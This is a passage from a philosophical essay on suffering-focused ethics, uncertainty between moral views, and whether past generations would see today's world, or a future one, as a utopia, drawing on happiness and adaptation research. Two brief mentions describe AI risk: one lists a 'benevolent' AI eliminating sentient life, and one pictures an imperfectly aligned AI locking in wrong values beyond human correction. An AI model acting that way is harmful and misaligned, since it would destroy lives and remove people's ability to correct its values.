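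Knutsson (2016) replies that Ord makes strong claims without necessary caveats and doesn't direct readers to published work that challenges them. Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* adds that the essay misrepresents both negative utilitarianism and the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought suffering makes a more urgent moral claim than happiness does. A shortage of supporters is also weak evidence against negative utilitarianism. It counts at most against the strictest version, which few people who give priority to suffering hold.

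The objection about killing everyone is more serious. Defenders often answer that classical utilitarianism has the same problem, since it could require killing all of humanity to replace it with happier beings. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who rejects negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism. This answer works against classical utilitarians, but not against someone who thinks killing people is wrong whatever the totals of happiness and suffering. A suffering-focused view can also include a rule against killing, though it is then no longer purely utilitarian. jonleighton and david-veldran list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of AI.

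A milder example shows more clearly what is wrong with counting only suffering. One option is a perfect utopia that lasts forever, in which one person has a very mild headache for one second. The other is that nothing exists at all. Anyone who counts only suffering must prefer the empty world. One person chose it, saying that serious suffering might develop later in the utopia, but became unsure when told that the example rules this out.

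The best defence of the empty world is that no one exists there to miss the utopia, whereas someone in the utopia does have the headache. But this reasoning treats a trivial pain as a reason against creating a world and an eternity of joy as no reason in favour of it. Most people will find that harder to believe than any of the premises behind it. The example doesn't count against Mayerfeld's or Vinding's views, because the headache is far from extreme and would still be trivial if given modest extra weight.

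Some views give suffering a fixed extra weight, for example by holding that it takes two units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. Ord objects that there are no natural units in which to compare them. Benthamite suggests in a video that we could create some. One unit of happiness would be the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering would be the suffering of the worst-off brain that could be built from the same number. This makes the ratio meaningful, but it also makes a moral claim depend on facts about engineering. If someone discovered how to build a brain that suffered twice as much from the same particles, the unit of suffering would double although nobody's moral view had changed. We could instead ask how much happiness would make up for a particular pain, such as an hour of toothache, which requires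 no universal unit.

A sharp line between extreme and ordinary suffering causes a different problem. Suppose that no amount of happiness can outweigh one person's pain at level 9, but that enough happiness can outweigh a trillion people's pain at level 8.9. If two worlds both contain that much happiness, the one with a trillion sufferers at level 8.9 is better than an empty world, while the one with a single sufferer at level 9 is worse than an empty world. The view therefore implies that one person's pain is worse than the barely milder pain of a trillion people. Its defenders can make the line vague or accept this result. Both replies have drawbacks, but some people will find them easier to accept than the claim that enough small pleasures could make up for a lifetime of torture.

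### When someone is unsure

Many people will be unable to decide between these views. For them, the result depends heavily on how the views are combined, and it may not be a compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who is equally confident in three views: a linear one, one that limits both how good and how bad things can be, and one that limits only how good they can be. On the third view, the worst feasible future again has a value of −10,000, compared with −1 on the other two.

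She has to choose between two plans. The safe plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split equally between a near-best future and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If we treat the near-best future as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst, and average the three views' figures directly, the safe plan is worth about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Almost all of that difference comes from her one-third credence in the view that sets no limit on how bad outcomes can be.

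But averaging the three views directly assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all of them. We could assume instead that a given torment is equally bad on the linear view and the view without a lower limit. The linear view's −1 is then as bad as the other's −10,000, so everything on the linear scale becomes 10,000 times as important, including the value of the best future. With the same figures, the ambitious plan is about ten times as good as the safe one. Taking suffering seriously as a possibility therefore doesn't automatically favour caution, though Moorhouse and MacAskill draw only tentative conclusions from such comparisons.

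### Whether the best possible outcome would contain suffering

Pearce thinks the best future would contain no suffering. He has argued since 1995 for using biotechnology to abolish it in humans and all other animals. He doesn't expect wealth or social reform to be enough, because each person's mood tends to return to a level that depends partly on their genes.

His evidence for this is uneven. Twin studies support a genetic influence on mood. He also cites research suggesting that people who become quadriplegic are no less happy after six months, but later surveys that followed people for years found lasting drops in life satisfaction after severe disability. Circumstances therefore seem to matter more than he suggests, although some people in excellent circumstances are still miserable.

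Pearce considers stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, but thinks uniform bliss would make people insensitive to what was happening around them and uninterested in raising children. He prefers to alter the genes that set our usual mood. His models are the rare people, called hyperthymic by psychiatrists, who are exceptionally happy nearly all the time but still energetic and responsive. If everyone were like them, or even happier, their moods would still rise and fall, but always above what he calls hedonic zero, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

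The proposal is meant to answer the objection that we need pain as a warning. A person who touches a hot stove must notice that something is wrong, but in principle a sudden fall from great pleasure to mild pleasure could alert her. We don't know whether it would make her pull her hand away as fast. A few hyperthymic people living among the rest of us also provide only limited evidence about how a society of them would cope.

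Other people think that some pain belongs in a good life even if it has no practical use. In *Serious Stories* (2009), an essay from the same series as *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky starts from the fact that stories are dull when nothing goes wrong. He would gladly get rid of pain that serves no purpose and agony that overwhelms people, but he is reluctant to accept Pearce's proposal to abolish pain and sorrow completely.

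Stories are a poor guide to what makes a good life, because readers enjoy shipwrecks that they would not want to experience. Grief supports Yudkowsky's side better. Suppose a father's son dies, and the father's mood drops from ecstatic to merely cheerful. He may remember his son clearly, speak at the funeral and look after the rest of the family, so the drop in mood has done everything that grief usually does. Many people would still feel that cheerfulness is the wrong response and that he can't have loved his son very much. Pearce could say that they are judging a new kind of mind by the standards of an old one. But if those people are right, the best possible outcome contains some suffering for as long as people in it can lose someone they love.

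This disagreement covers only a small part of the suffering in the world, because both sides would remove nearly everything that makes people suffer now. Nobody needs factory farms or chronic back pain to love their children, and the child in the basement gains nothing from its misery.

Even if the ideal outcome contained no suffering, a large civilisation would find it extremely hard to achieve. If each of 10²² star systems had a one in a trillion chance of a lasting atrocity, we should expect ten billion of them to have one. Anyone who sets a low limit on value and counts good and bad separately might therefore prefer nine star systems with no suffering to a civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy.

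## How the present looks by the standards of past generations

The claim that people will suffer in any world short of the best relies on the idea that our ancestors would have seen our world as a utopia. We can judge that idea only indirectly, from what some of them wrote about their hopes and what historians have learned about how they lived.

### Early death, hunger and poverty

*The Golden Age of Humanity?* (Pinker and Tupy, 2025) reports that a European baby could expect to live 33 years in 1800, compared with 79 today. Before 1900, between a third and a half of European children died before age five, while about 0.3 per cent do now. Pinker and Tupy add that famines came about once a decade and could kill a quarter of the population, and that around 1800 nine in ten people worldwide lived in what we would call extreme poverty.

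Life expectancy can be 33 even when most people live well past that age, because deaths in childhood lower the average. If 40 per cent of children die at the age of one and everyone else lives to 55, the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 55 = 33.4 years. In this example, nearly half of the rise to 79 comes from keeping children alive. Parents in 1800 could expect to bury at least one child, so they would almost certainly have envied how many of our children survive.

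The claim about our ancestors is really about rich countries, since the figures for the whole world are worse. The United Nations estimates that global life expectancy was about 73 years in 2024, far above any country's in 1800. But about 3.7 per cent of children, or 4.8 million, still died before the age of five in 2023. About 673 million people, 8.2 per cent of the world's population, were hungry in 2024. The World Bank estimated that about a tenth of humanity would be in extreme poverty in 2025, living on less than $3 a day. (Pinker and Tupy's figure of just under 9 per cent fits the lower poverty line that the Bank used until that year.) A visitor from 1800 who arrived in a village with no clinic and no clean water would recognise much of his own life.

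### What earlier writers hoped for

The Land of Cockaigne was a medieval fantasy in which roast geese fly to the table, rivers run with wine and nobody works. In More's *Utopia*, people hold all property in common and share out the work. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) takes a man from the Boston of 1887 to the year 2000, when the nation runs all industry and gives everyone an equal income. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the leading countries would have solved the economic problem, and that people would then struggle to fill their free time.

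| Source | Hope | Rich countries today |
|---|---|---|
| Cockaigne | Unlimited food | Yes for most people, and obesity is a bigger problem than famine |
| Cockaigne | No work | No |
| Cockaigne | Eternal youth, in some versions | Longer lives, but no cure for ageing |
| More | A six-hour working day | Seven or eight hours for most full-time workers |
| More | Good public hospitals for everyone | Mostly, with large gaps in some countries |
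| More | No money or private property | No |
| Bellamy | Music at home at any hour | Yes, with far more choice than he imagined |
| Bellamy | Equal incomes | No |
| Bellamy | Retirement at 45 | Usually in the sixties |
| Keynes | Incomes four to eight times as high | Yes, in Britain and the United States |
| Keynes | A 15-hour working week | No, though people study for longer and spend more years in retirement |
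| Keynes | An end to the love of money | No |

Rich countries have done best at fulfilling hopes that depended on producing more, and worst at fulfilling those that required people to share differently or want less. There are exceptions, since public hospitals succeeded despite depending on sharing, and ageing remains unsolved although it is a technical problem. But the pattern suggests that an ancestor's verdict on the present would depend on which hopes mattered most to him. A hungry peasant who dreamed of Cockaigne would be easier to please than Bellamy, who would still find both millionaires and beggars in Boston.

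When Bellamy's hero hears music piped into a private house, he says that people of his own time would have thought such an invention the limit of human happiness. Billions of people can now play almost any recording on a phone, and hardly any of them think they have reached that limit.

The old utopias also look much worse to us than they did to their first readers. More's Utopians keep slaves, and anyone who twice travels without permission becomes one. Bellamy's citizens must serve in an industrial army until they are 45. Few people today would move to either place, though both offer things we still lack.

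### Riches that were supposed to be enough

In *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong estimates that average income per head was 8.8 times as high in 2010 as in 1870. He starts from a guess that humanity's stock of useful ideas grew 21.5-fold. He then divides by the square root of 6, because the population grew sixfold and more people make resources scarcer:

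21.5 ÷ √6 ≈ 8.8.

DeLong calls the estimate crude. At the 2.1 per cent annual growth rate he gives, ideas would multiply by only about 18 over 140 years, which would make people about 7.5 times as rich. His argument works equally well with either number.

DeLong thinks people in 1870, if told how rich we would become, would almost surely have expected a paradise. They would have assumed such wealth could remove all but the most trivial problems. By 2010 the world had global warming, a deep recession and great inequality, and since 1870 it had seen the bloodiest tyrannies on record. He still judges the period much more marvellous than terrible by the standards of earlier history.

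His explanation is that markets are very good at giving people with valuable property what they want. But people also think they have a right to a community, a decent income and some stability, whether or not they own anything, and a market provides these only by accident. People tried to secure them by other means, ranging from social democracy to fascism.

DeLong's imagined listeners hear only a figure for our wealth, and they expect a utopia because they assume that people so rich would have used their wealth well. If they could visit a modern city, they might marvel at the hospital and then ask why a man was sleeping outside it. Their reaction to our wealth is therefore poor evidence of how they would react to our society. The same applies to forecasts of abundance from AI, which can sound like forecasts of utopia because we assume the abundance will be used well.

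### What an ancestor might abhor

A visitor from the past could admire our hospitals and be appalled by almost everything else. A devout fourteenth-century Christian might be most dismayed that so many Europeans no longer believe in God. The writer Paul Kingsnorth has a similar complaint today. According to Pinker and Tupy, he believes that the West has lost the sacred story that sustained it for 1,500 years and that its people now live among ruins.

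Pinker and Tupy reply that life in medieval Christendom was cruel as well as short. Courts routinely used torture, and European homicide rates were around 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century, compared with about 1 now. Pinker and Tupy think people can find meaning in knowledge and in reducing suffering.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that medieval people were safer or kinder than we are, but it wouldn't persuade the devout visitor. Pinker and Tupy point out that for someone who believes in immortal souls, life on earth is a tiny fraction of a person's existence. He could accept all their figures and conclude that we had each gained 46 years on earth but lost eternal life. About three-quarters of the world's people still identify with some religion, but he would regard most of them as heretics or infidels. We may think he is wrong about souls, but if we correct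 his beliefs before asking for his verdict, we are no longer asking what our ancestors would think.

Yudkowsky generalises the point in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), where "eutopia" means any truly good future. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the present. Franklin was clever and open-minded, so he would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. By the same reasoning, a future much better than our world would probably contain things that shock us.

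If so, neither our approval nor our horror reliably shows whether a future is good. A future that pleased us in every detail might have kept some of our mistakes. But our fear of a future isn't evidence that it is good, since a modern dictatorship would have frightened Franklin too.

An outsider can also miss what people value in their own lives. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of our jobs were fake, and that we were playing games to amuse ourselves because we had plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people who do them.

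The farmer in Altman's comparison would see our abundance but not why anyone would care about a quarterly report. Some workers today share his doubts about modern jobs. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 37 per cent of British workers said their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. The comparison therefore doesn't justify Altman's confidence that future workers will find their work meaningful, though most workers today do seem to find some point in theirs.

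### Whether people feel the difference

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described a puzzle now called the Easterlin paradox. At any given time, richer people tend to say they are happier than poorer people in the same country do, and the same is true of people in rich countries compared with people in poor ones. But when a country grows richer over several decades, its average reported happiness hardly changes.

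Easterlin's main explanation was that people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they never get closer to having what they want. He also thought that people compare themselves with others. If happiness depends on being richer than one's neighbours, a general rise in incomes does not change average happiness.

In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox. Using data from more countries, they found that satisfaction rose with national income and did not level off at any point. They also found that satisfaction had risen over time in many countries as their economies grew. Some series that looked flat, including Japan's, contained breaks where the survey question had changed. But the United States remained an exception, because Americans had grown much richer without reporting more happiness.

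The paradox is still disputed. Prati and Senik (2026) report in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that satisfaction has stayed flat in most of Western Europe and North America, but that the paradox doesn't hold in China or in Central and Eastern Europe. They also suggest that people might feel much better than their grandparents did and still report the same satisfaction.

### Whether people move the scale

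Many surveys ask people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. If people's idea of the best possible life improves, a woman might feel better than her grandmother did and still choose the same step, say 7. Average ratings could therefore stay flat even as people feel better.

Prati and Senik call this rescaling, and contrast it with the view that rising aspirations cancel the improvement in how people feel. Let *c* stand for someone's circumstances and *a* for their aspirations. Let *h* be the satisfaction they feel and *f* the way they turn that feeling into a number. If aspirations affect the feeling itself, then

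reported satisfaction = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*)).

If aspirations affect only the answer, then

reported satisfaction = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*).

Both formulas can produce the same flat line, so present-day ratings alone can't be used to tell which is right. Prati and Senik therefore also use a question that asks people where they stood on the ladder five years ago. They collected American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that included both questions, most with 1,000 to 2,000 respondents.

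The average rating Americans gave their lives rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 6.81 in 1964, a gain of 0.23. But in 1964 people rated their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92, so by their 1964 standards the gain was 0.89. If they remembered their feelings correctly, their standards had risen.

People may also misremember. To estimate by how much, Prati and Senik surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that nobody's rating scale would change in so short a time. On average, people rated their lives of two weeks earlier 0.12 points lower than they had at the time. Adding this to the remembered 5.92 gives 6.04, so on their 1964 scale people would have rated their 1959 lives 6.04, compared with the 6.58 they gave in 1959.

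Two simple methods convert the 1964 average back to the 1959 scale. If the whole ladder moved up, it moved by 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54, and the 1964 average becomes 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35. If the bottom stayed fixed and the ladder stretched, it stretched by a factor of 6.58 ÷ 6.04 = 1.09, and the average becomes 7.42.

Prati and Senik repeat this step for each five-year period up to 2008. If the ladder stretched, American satisfaction reached 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times its starting level. If the ladder moved up, satisfaction roughly doubled. Over the same period, income per head almost tripled. The uncorrected average rose by only 0.7 points, from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008. Most of that rise came when the data switched from one survey to another, and there is no clear trend within any survey.

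### How much of the correction to believe

The correction adds up nine steps, so a small error in each matters a great deal. The most doubtful assumption is that people misjudge their lives of five years ago by the same 0.12 points as their lives of two weeks ago. To support it, Prati and Senik compared what 557 British people remembered of their incomes with what they had reported at the time, and found that the average error was the same after two years as after one. But people can remember an income more easily than a feeling, and five years is much longer than two.

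They tried larger memory errors, up to 0.6 points, and satisfaction still rose. Going by the survey averages, the correction would vanish only if people underrated their past lives by about three-quarters of a point each time. An error that large is conceivable. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), Prati and Senik used surveys of more than 50,000 Europeans and found that people tend to understate their past happiness and overstate how much it has improved. They treated the gap between memory and record as a bias in that paper, but in the newer one they treat most of it as a change of scale.

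Prati and Senik argue that the corrected measure is more accurate because it more closely matches events in people's lives. Among 990 people in Britain, events such as a new job or the end of a debt explained about 3 per cent of the changes in ordinary ratings but 10 or 11 per cent of the changes in corrected ones. The corrected measure also better matched people's own reports of whether they felt better or worse than a year before.

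This is weaker support than it seems. When the ladder only moves up or down, the corrected change over a year is today's rating minus the remembered one, with a small fixed adjustment. Both ratings come from the same interview as the question about feeling better or worse, so someone who believes their life has improved will give consistent answers even if their memory is wrong.

Prati and Senik looked for rescaling more directly by asking 1,627 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years. Forty-two per cent said it was now higher and 20 per cent said it was lower. This suggests that some rescaling happens, though it can't show how much.

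Ukrainians gave the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Few people would believe that the war made no difference to how they felt, and the corrected measure fell by almost two steps. Ratings can therefore stay the same when life gets worse, as well as when it improves. If a badly run future slowly got worse, its inhabitants might keep giving it the same rating.

Prati and Senik call both the flat line and the corrected one, which shows American satisfaction doubling, implausibly extreme. They think the truth lies between them, because people's feelings probably adapt to better circumstances too. So if the people in common-sense utopia gave their lives 7 out of 10, we could not conclude that they felt no better than we do.

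We could learn more by asking people to compare their lives with the past. In every American survey in the series, respondents rated their present lives above their lives five years earlier, by 0.74 points on average, even though they placed themselves no higher on the ladder than earlier respondents had.

### High satisfaction with little money

People who imagine a miserable ancestor amazed by our supermarkets assume that people without our wealth are unhappy. In 2024 Eric Galbraith and his colleagues published *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, a study of people who live largely outside the industrial economy, many of them Indigenous. According to Neuroscience News, they surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world, and only 64 per cent of the households had any cash income.

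The average rating was 6.8 out of 10. The lowest site averaged 5.1, but four sites averaged more than 8, a level typical of Scandinavia. Big Think quotes the researchers' estimate that most of the sites had yearly incomes below $1,000 per person, and adds that countries usually need a GDP of more than $40,000 per person to reach such ratings. Christopher Barrington-Leigh, one of the researchers, suggests in a McGill University article on the survey that relationships with other people and living things strongly affect how we see our lives.

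A rating of 8 from a villager may not mean the same as an 8 from a Dane, because each judges against the lives they know about. The very low ratings at some sites also show that living without much money does not guarantee happiness. Surveys include only the living, so surviving adults could still report high satisfaction in a society where a third of the children died.

These communities aren't our ancestors either, since they live in a world with vaccines and mobile phones, even if their access is limited. But the study weakens the assumption that people in the past were miserable. A contented farmer in 1400 might want our medicine very much and still not want to live among strangers in a tower block. For him, our world would be better in one respect and perhaps worse in others, so it would be far from a utopia.

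### When problems become rare

People might also fail to notice progress because they widen their idea of what counts as a problem. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this in seven experiments with Harvard students, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging in colour from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at 50 per cent for one group and fell in stages from 50 to 6 per cent for the other.

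Students who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call some dots in the middle of the colour range blue that they had earlier called purple. Students for whom blue dots didn't become rarer judged these colours the same way throughout. The effect still occurred when students were warned that blue dots would become rarer. It also occurred when they were told to be consistent and the five most consistent were offered $10, though it was somewhat smaller. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students narrowed their idea of blue.

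The later experiments involved judgements closer to moral ones. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and began to see threats in milder faces as the threatening ones became rare. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. As the clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, the students became more likely to reject borderline ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

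Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to solve a social problem may not recognise their success, because they judge each new case against conditions they have already improved. People in a good-enough future might do the same. If nobody went hungry or died young, they might talk about loneliness or dull work the way we talk about famine, and report as many serious problems as we do.

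But widening a category isn't always a mistake. People once wrongly excluded a husband's violence from what they called assault. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such expansions are good or bad in general. In the dot experiment, a dot's colour doesn't depend on the other dots, so the shift in people's judgments is clearly an error. In ethics, though, people who have dealt with the worst abuses may finally have time to notice smaller but real ones.

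It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. The students made hundreds of quick decisions with no consequences for anyone, whereas social change takes decades. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, has found the opposite effect, with people missing more targets when targets become rare. One possible reason for the difference is that searchers can find out that they missed something, while nobody could tell the students that a face was objectively not a threat.

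Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to a further limit. In other researchers' experiments, people widened their idea of who was overweight when judging women's bodies but not men's. An automatic response to rarity should have appeared for both. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a similar task, and it became less likely to use the rare category, the opposite of the effect. They conclude that learning from a sequence of examples may not be enough to produce the effect, and that cultural expectations may help shape it.

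### How far the comparison can carry

Together these findings suggest that people in a good-enough future would agree that their lives were better than ours, provided they knew how we lived. They would be less likely to call their world a utopia unprompted. Hardly anyone in a rich country calls it a utopia now, even though it has fulfilled several hopes that earlier writers thought extravagant. Complaints from people in that future would not show that their world was bad or that they were suffering, since people can rate their lives highly and still see plenty to fix.

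Whether our ancestors would approve of the present depends on which ancestors we choose. A woman enslaved in Virginia in 1800 might find the legal abolition of slavery more wonderful than any machine, while her owner would see it as robbery. People who say what "our ancestors" would think usually leave out the owner or assume he would change his mind. He might after living here for some years, but by then he would be judging the present by our values rather than by those he held in 1800.

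The comparison is even harder to extend to a future shaped by an imperfectly aligned AI. The values of 1800 turned into ours through argument, protest and changes in how people lived, and each generation could undo what the last had done. People also kept the same basic capacities for pain, boredom and love. An AI that locked in slightly wrong values might take away both people's ability to undo earlier changes and these shared capacities. Our ancestors would like much of our world despite having rather different values, which shows that some differences in values are harmless, but not that an AI's would be.

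The psychological evidence is limited in a similar way, because it comes from people with ordinary human brains, whose standards shift with their circumstances. If future people changed their own genes so that they were nearly always happy, as Pearce hopes, they might always call their world a utopia. We could not use the history of living standards to judge whether they were right.

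## Whether people suffer because they know something better is possible

One claim is that people will suffer until the world reaches the global optimum, or until nobody realises that it hasn't. This assumes that there is a best outcome, that people can tell they have fallen short of it, and that knowing this hurts. People could be pained by the thought of a better world even if there were no best one, but under this claim only ignorance could then end their suffering.

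### Whether there is a best outcome

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a 1983 puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock about when to drink a wine that gets better forever. If the wine's owner will also live forever, there is no best day to drink it, because the wine would always be better the next day. But if she always waits for a better day, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it today.

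How much the owner misses by opening the wine depends on how it improves. Suppose its quality after *n* years is 100 − 100/(*n* + 1). It scores 50 after one year, 90 after nine and 99 after 99, but it never reaches 100. An owner who opens it after 99 years misses less than one point. If its quality is instead *n*, she could always have doubled it by waiting as long again. Both wines keep improving forever, so a society in the position of either owner could never reach a global optimum. If people suffer because they know something better is possible, they would suffer in both cases for as long as they noticed the shortfall. That is hard to believe in the first case, because the shortfall soon becomes too small for anyone to care about.

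Theologians have long argued about whether there is a best possible world. Thomas Aquinas held that God could always make something better than what he has made. Leibniz replied in 1710 that without a best world, God would have had no reason to choose any particular one and would have created nothing. Critics of Leibniz say that any world would be better with one more happy creature in it. His defenders can answer that an extra creature might make the whole worse. In 1994 Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder added that if every world has a better one above it, even a perfect creator must pick a world that isn't the best, so picking one doesn't show that the creator is flawed. By the same reasoning, if there is always a better possible society, people might still regret not living in the best one, but nobody could have avoided that.

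Physics gives some reason to think a best outcome exists. If humanity can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy, there may be only a finite number of arrangements that differ in any way that matters. Someone could in principle compare them one by one, keeping the better each time, and end with one that no other beats. But if some arrangements can't be compared, there may be several that no other beats and no single best one. People living in one of these would know of nothing better, so for suffering to end, the claim should require only that nothing better is available. Even then, there would be so many arrangements that a society would almost certainly never reach an unbeaten one, which means that in practice the claim implies endless suffering whether or not a best outcome exists.

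### Whether people can tell that they have fallen short

Suppose a society can organise itself in nine ways, and that each step to a neighbouring letter is a small change.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

A society at C is at a local optimum, because B and D are both worse. The global optimum is H, but to get there by small steps the society would have to go through F, where life is less than half as good as at C. If its members tried D and then E, they would see life get steadily worse and would probably go back, convinced that they had been right.

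For example, a town that shortens its working day by an hour may lose trade to its neighbours and give up the experiment. Everyone might be better off if all the towns did it together, but no town could discover this by experimenting alone. They could learn it from a country that already works shorter hours, or from a good theory of how towns compete. If one AI had organised the whole world in the same way, there would be no such country to learn from.

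"Realising" that the world falls short can also mean two different things. One is knowing that some better society is possible, which almost anyone can work out, since it would be a big coincidence if their own were the best. The other is knowing what the better society is like, which is much harder. The first kind of knowledge seems unlikely to upset many people, whereas somebody might well grieve over a particular better world they could describe. The claim is much less plausible if people at C know only that some other letter must be better.

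Some shortfalls, such as the small population of common-sense utopia, would probably go unnoticed even by people who had all the facts. People can also make the opposite mistake and long for a better world that isn't possible. They suffer because they believe in that better world, whether or not the belief is true, so even a society at the global optimum could contain people who suffer from comparing it with something better.

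### What happens when life gets better

Nobody has measured how much people suffer from knowing that their world is not the best possible. Research on hedonic adaptation addresses the related question of whether people who get something better soon want more and end up feeling as they did before.

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners took less pleasure in everyday events than the comparison group did. The researchers had predicted both results. They expected winners to find ordinary pleasures dull after the thrill of winning, and to enjoy the new pleasures that money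 could buy less as they got used to them.

The paralysed group was less happy than the winners, with an average of 2.96, though many people have heard that the two groups were equally happy. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert helped spread the error in a popular talk, and Collins, in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*, quotes his later admission that he had misstated the facts.

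With only 22 winners, the study could easily have missed a real gain in happiness. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, re-expressed its result as an effect per $100,000 won. The average prize was about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, their figures imply that an average win raised happiness by about 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.7, and a rise of 0.7 would be a large improvement.

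Lindqvist and colleagues then ran a much bigger study, surveying 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared people who had the same chance of winning each prize but won different amounts, so luck alone determined who got more. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, and the researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any answers.

Each $100,000 won raised satisfaction with life by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At that rate, it would take about $1.4 million to gain one point. The gain showed no sign of fading, even among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and weren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

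If the winners' wants had grown as fast as their wealth, their satisfaction should have returned to its earlier level, but it didn't. Their day-to-day feelings may have changed very little, but that isn't evidence of suffering either, because people can feel much as they did before they won without being distressed by the thought of a bigger prize. The winners also became richer while their neighbours did not, so they can tell us little about the effects of a whole country growing richer, on which the evidence is mixed.

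### Gaps between what people have and what they want

In 1985 the philosopher Alex Michalos proposed that people's satisfaction depends on the gaps they see between what they have and what they want, what other people have, the best they have had before, what they expected to have by now, what they expect to have in future, what they need, and what they think they deserve. He suggested that the other comparisons affect satisfaction largely by changing the gap between what people have and what they want.

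The best possible outcome isn't on the list of comparisons, so on this theory, learning about it would make someone less satisfied only if it changed one of the comparisons that are. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7 and wants an 8, so her gap is 1. She then reads that lives worth 50 are possible. Her gap stays at 1 if she still wants an 8, but it grows to 43 if the same knowledge makes her want a 50.

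The theory also suggests that people in a good-enough future might not mind knowing that a better world was possible in principle, but might mind very much if another planet had achieved one, or if they thought the founders had thrown away something their descendants deserved. However, most of the evidence for the theory comes from surveys that measure the gaps and satisfaction at the same time, so it may partly reflect unhappy people perceiving more gaps.

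### People who always look for the best

Psychologists have also compared maximisers, who try to find the best option, with satisficers, who stop at one that is good enough. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) presents a questionnaire to tell them apart. In seven samples, people who scored higher on maximising tended to be less happy and less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression.

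Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, looked at whether maximisers at least get better results. They recruited 548 final-year students at 11 American colleges and universities, and surveyed them in November, February and May as they looked for jobs. The students rated their agreement with statements such as one about checking other radio stations even when they were fairly satisfied with the current one.

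| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted, from 1 to 9 | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in May, from 1 to 9 | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Fantasising about quite different jobs, from 1 to 9 | 5.17 | 4.02 |

In a study of student job-seekers by Iyengar and colleagues, maximisers earned 20 per cent more but felt worse. When the study controlled for how much students fantasised about other jobs and wished they had pursued more options, the link between maximising and satisfaction halved and was no longer statistically significant. This is probably the best evidence that thinking about missed alternatives can make people less satisfied with a good result.

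But the maximisers were not miserable. Their average satisfaction was 7 out of 9, and their negative feelings were below the middle of the scale. The analysis of satisfaction also covered only about 130 students, who answered before they had started their jobs. It is also uncertain whether thinking about other jobs caused the dissatisfaction. The students reported their fantasies in February, before the final survey, which gives some support to that explanation. But they reported their regret about not pursuing more options at the same time as their satisfaction, and students who disliked their offers had good reason to wish they had looked further.

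Later researchers questioned whether maximisers are unhappy. In *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?* (2008), Highhouse, Diab and Gillespie developed a different questionnaire, whose scores did not correlate with life satisfaction. They suggested that poor measurement might explain the original finding. In *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures of the maximizing tendency* (2011), Rim, Turner and colleagues confirmed over four studies that the original questionnaire measures three separate things: high standards, searching for alternatives, and difficulty in deciding. Gergana Nenkov, Schwartz and others had already reported in 2008 that low wellbeing was linked mainly to difficulty in deciding, less to searching, and little to high standards.

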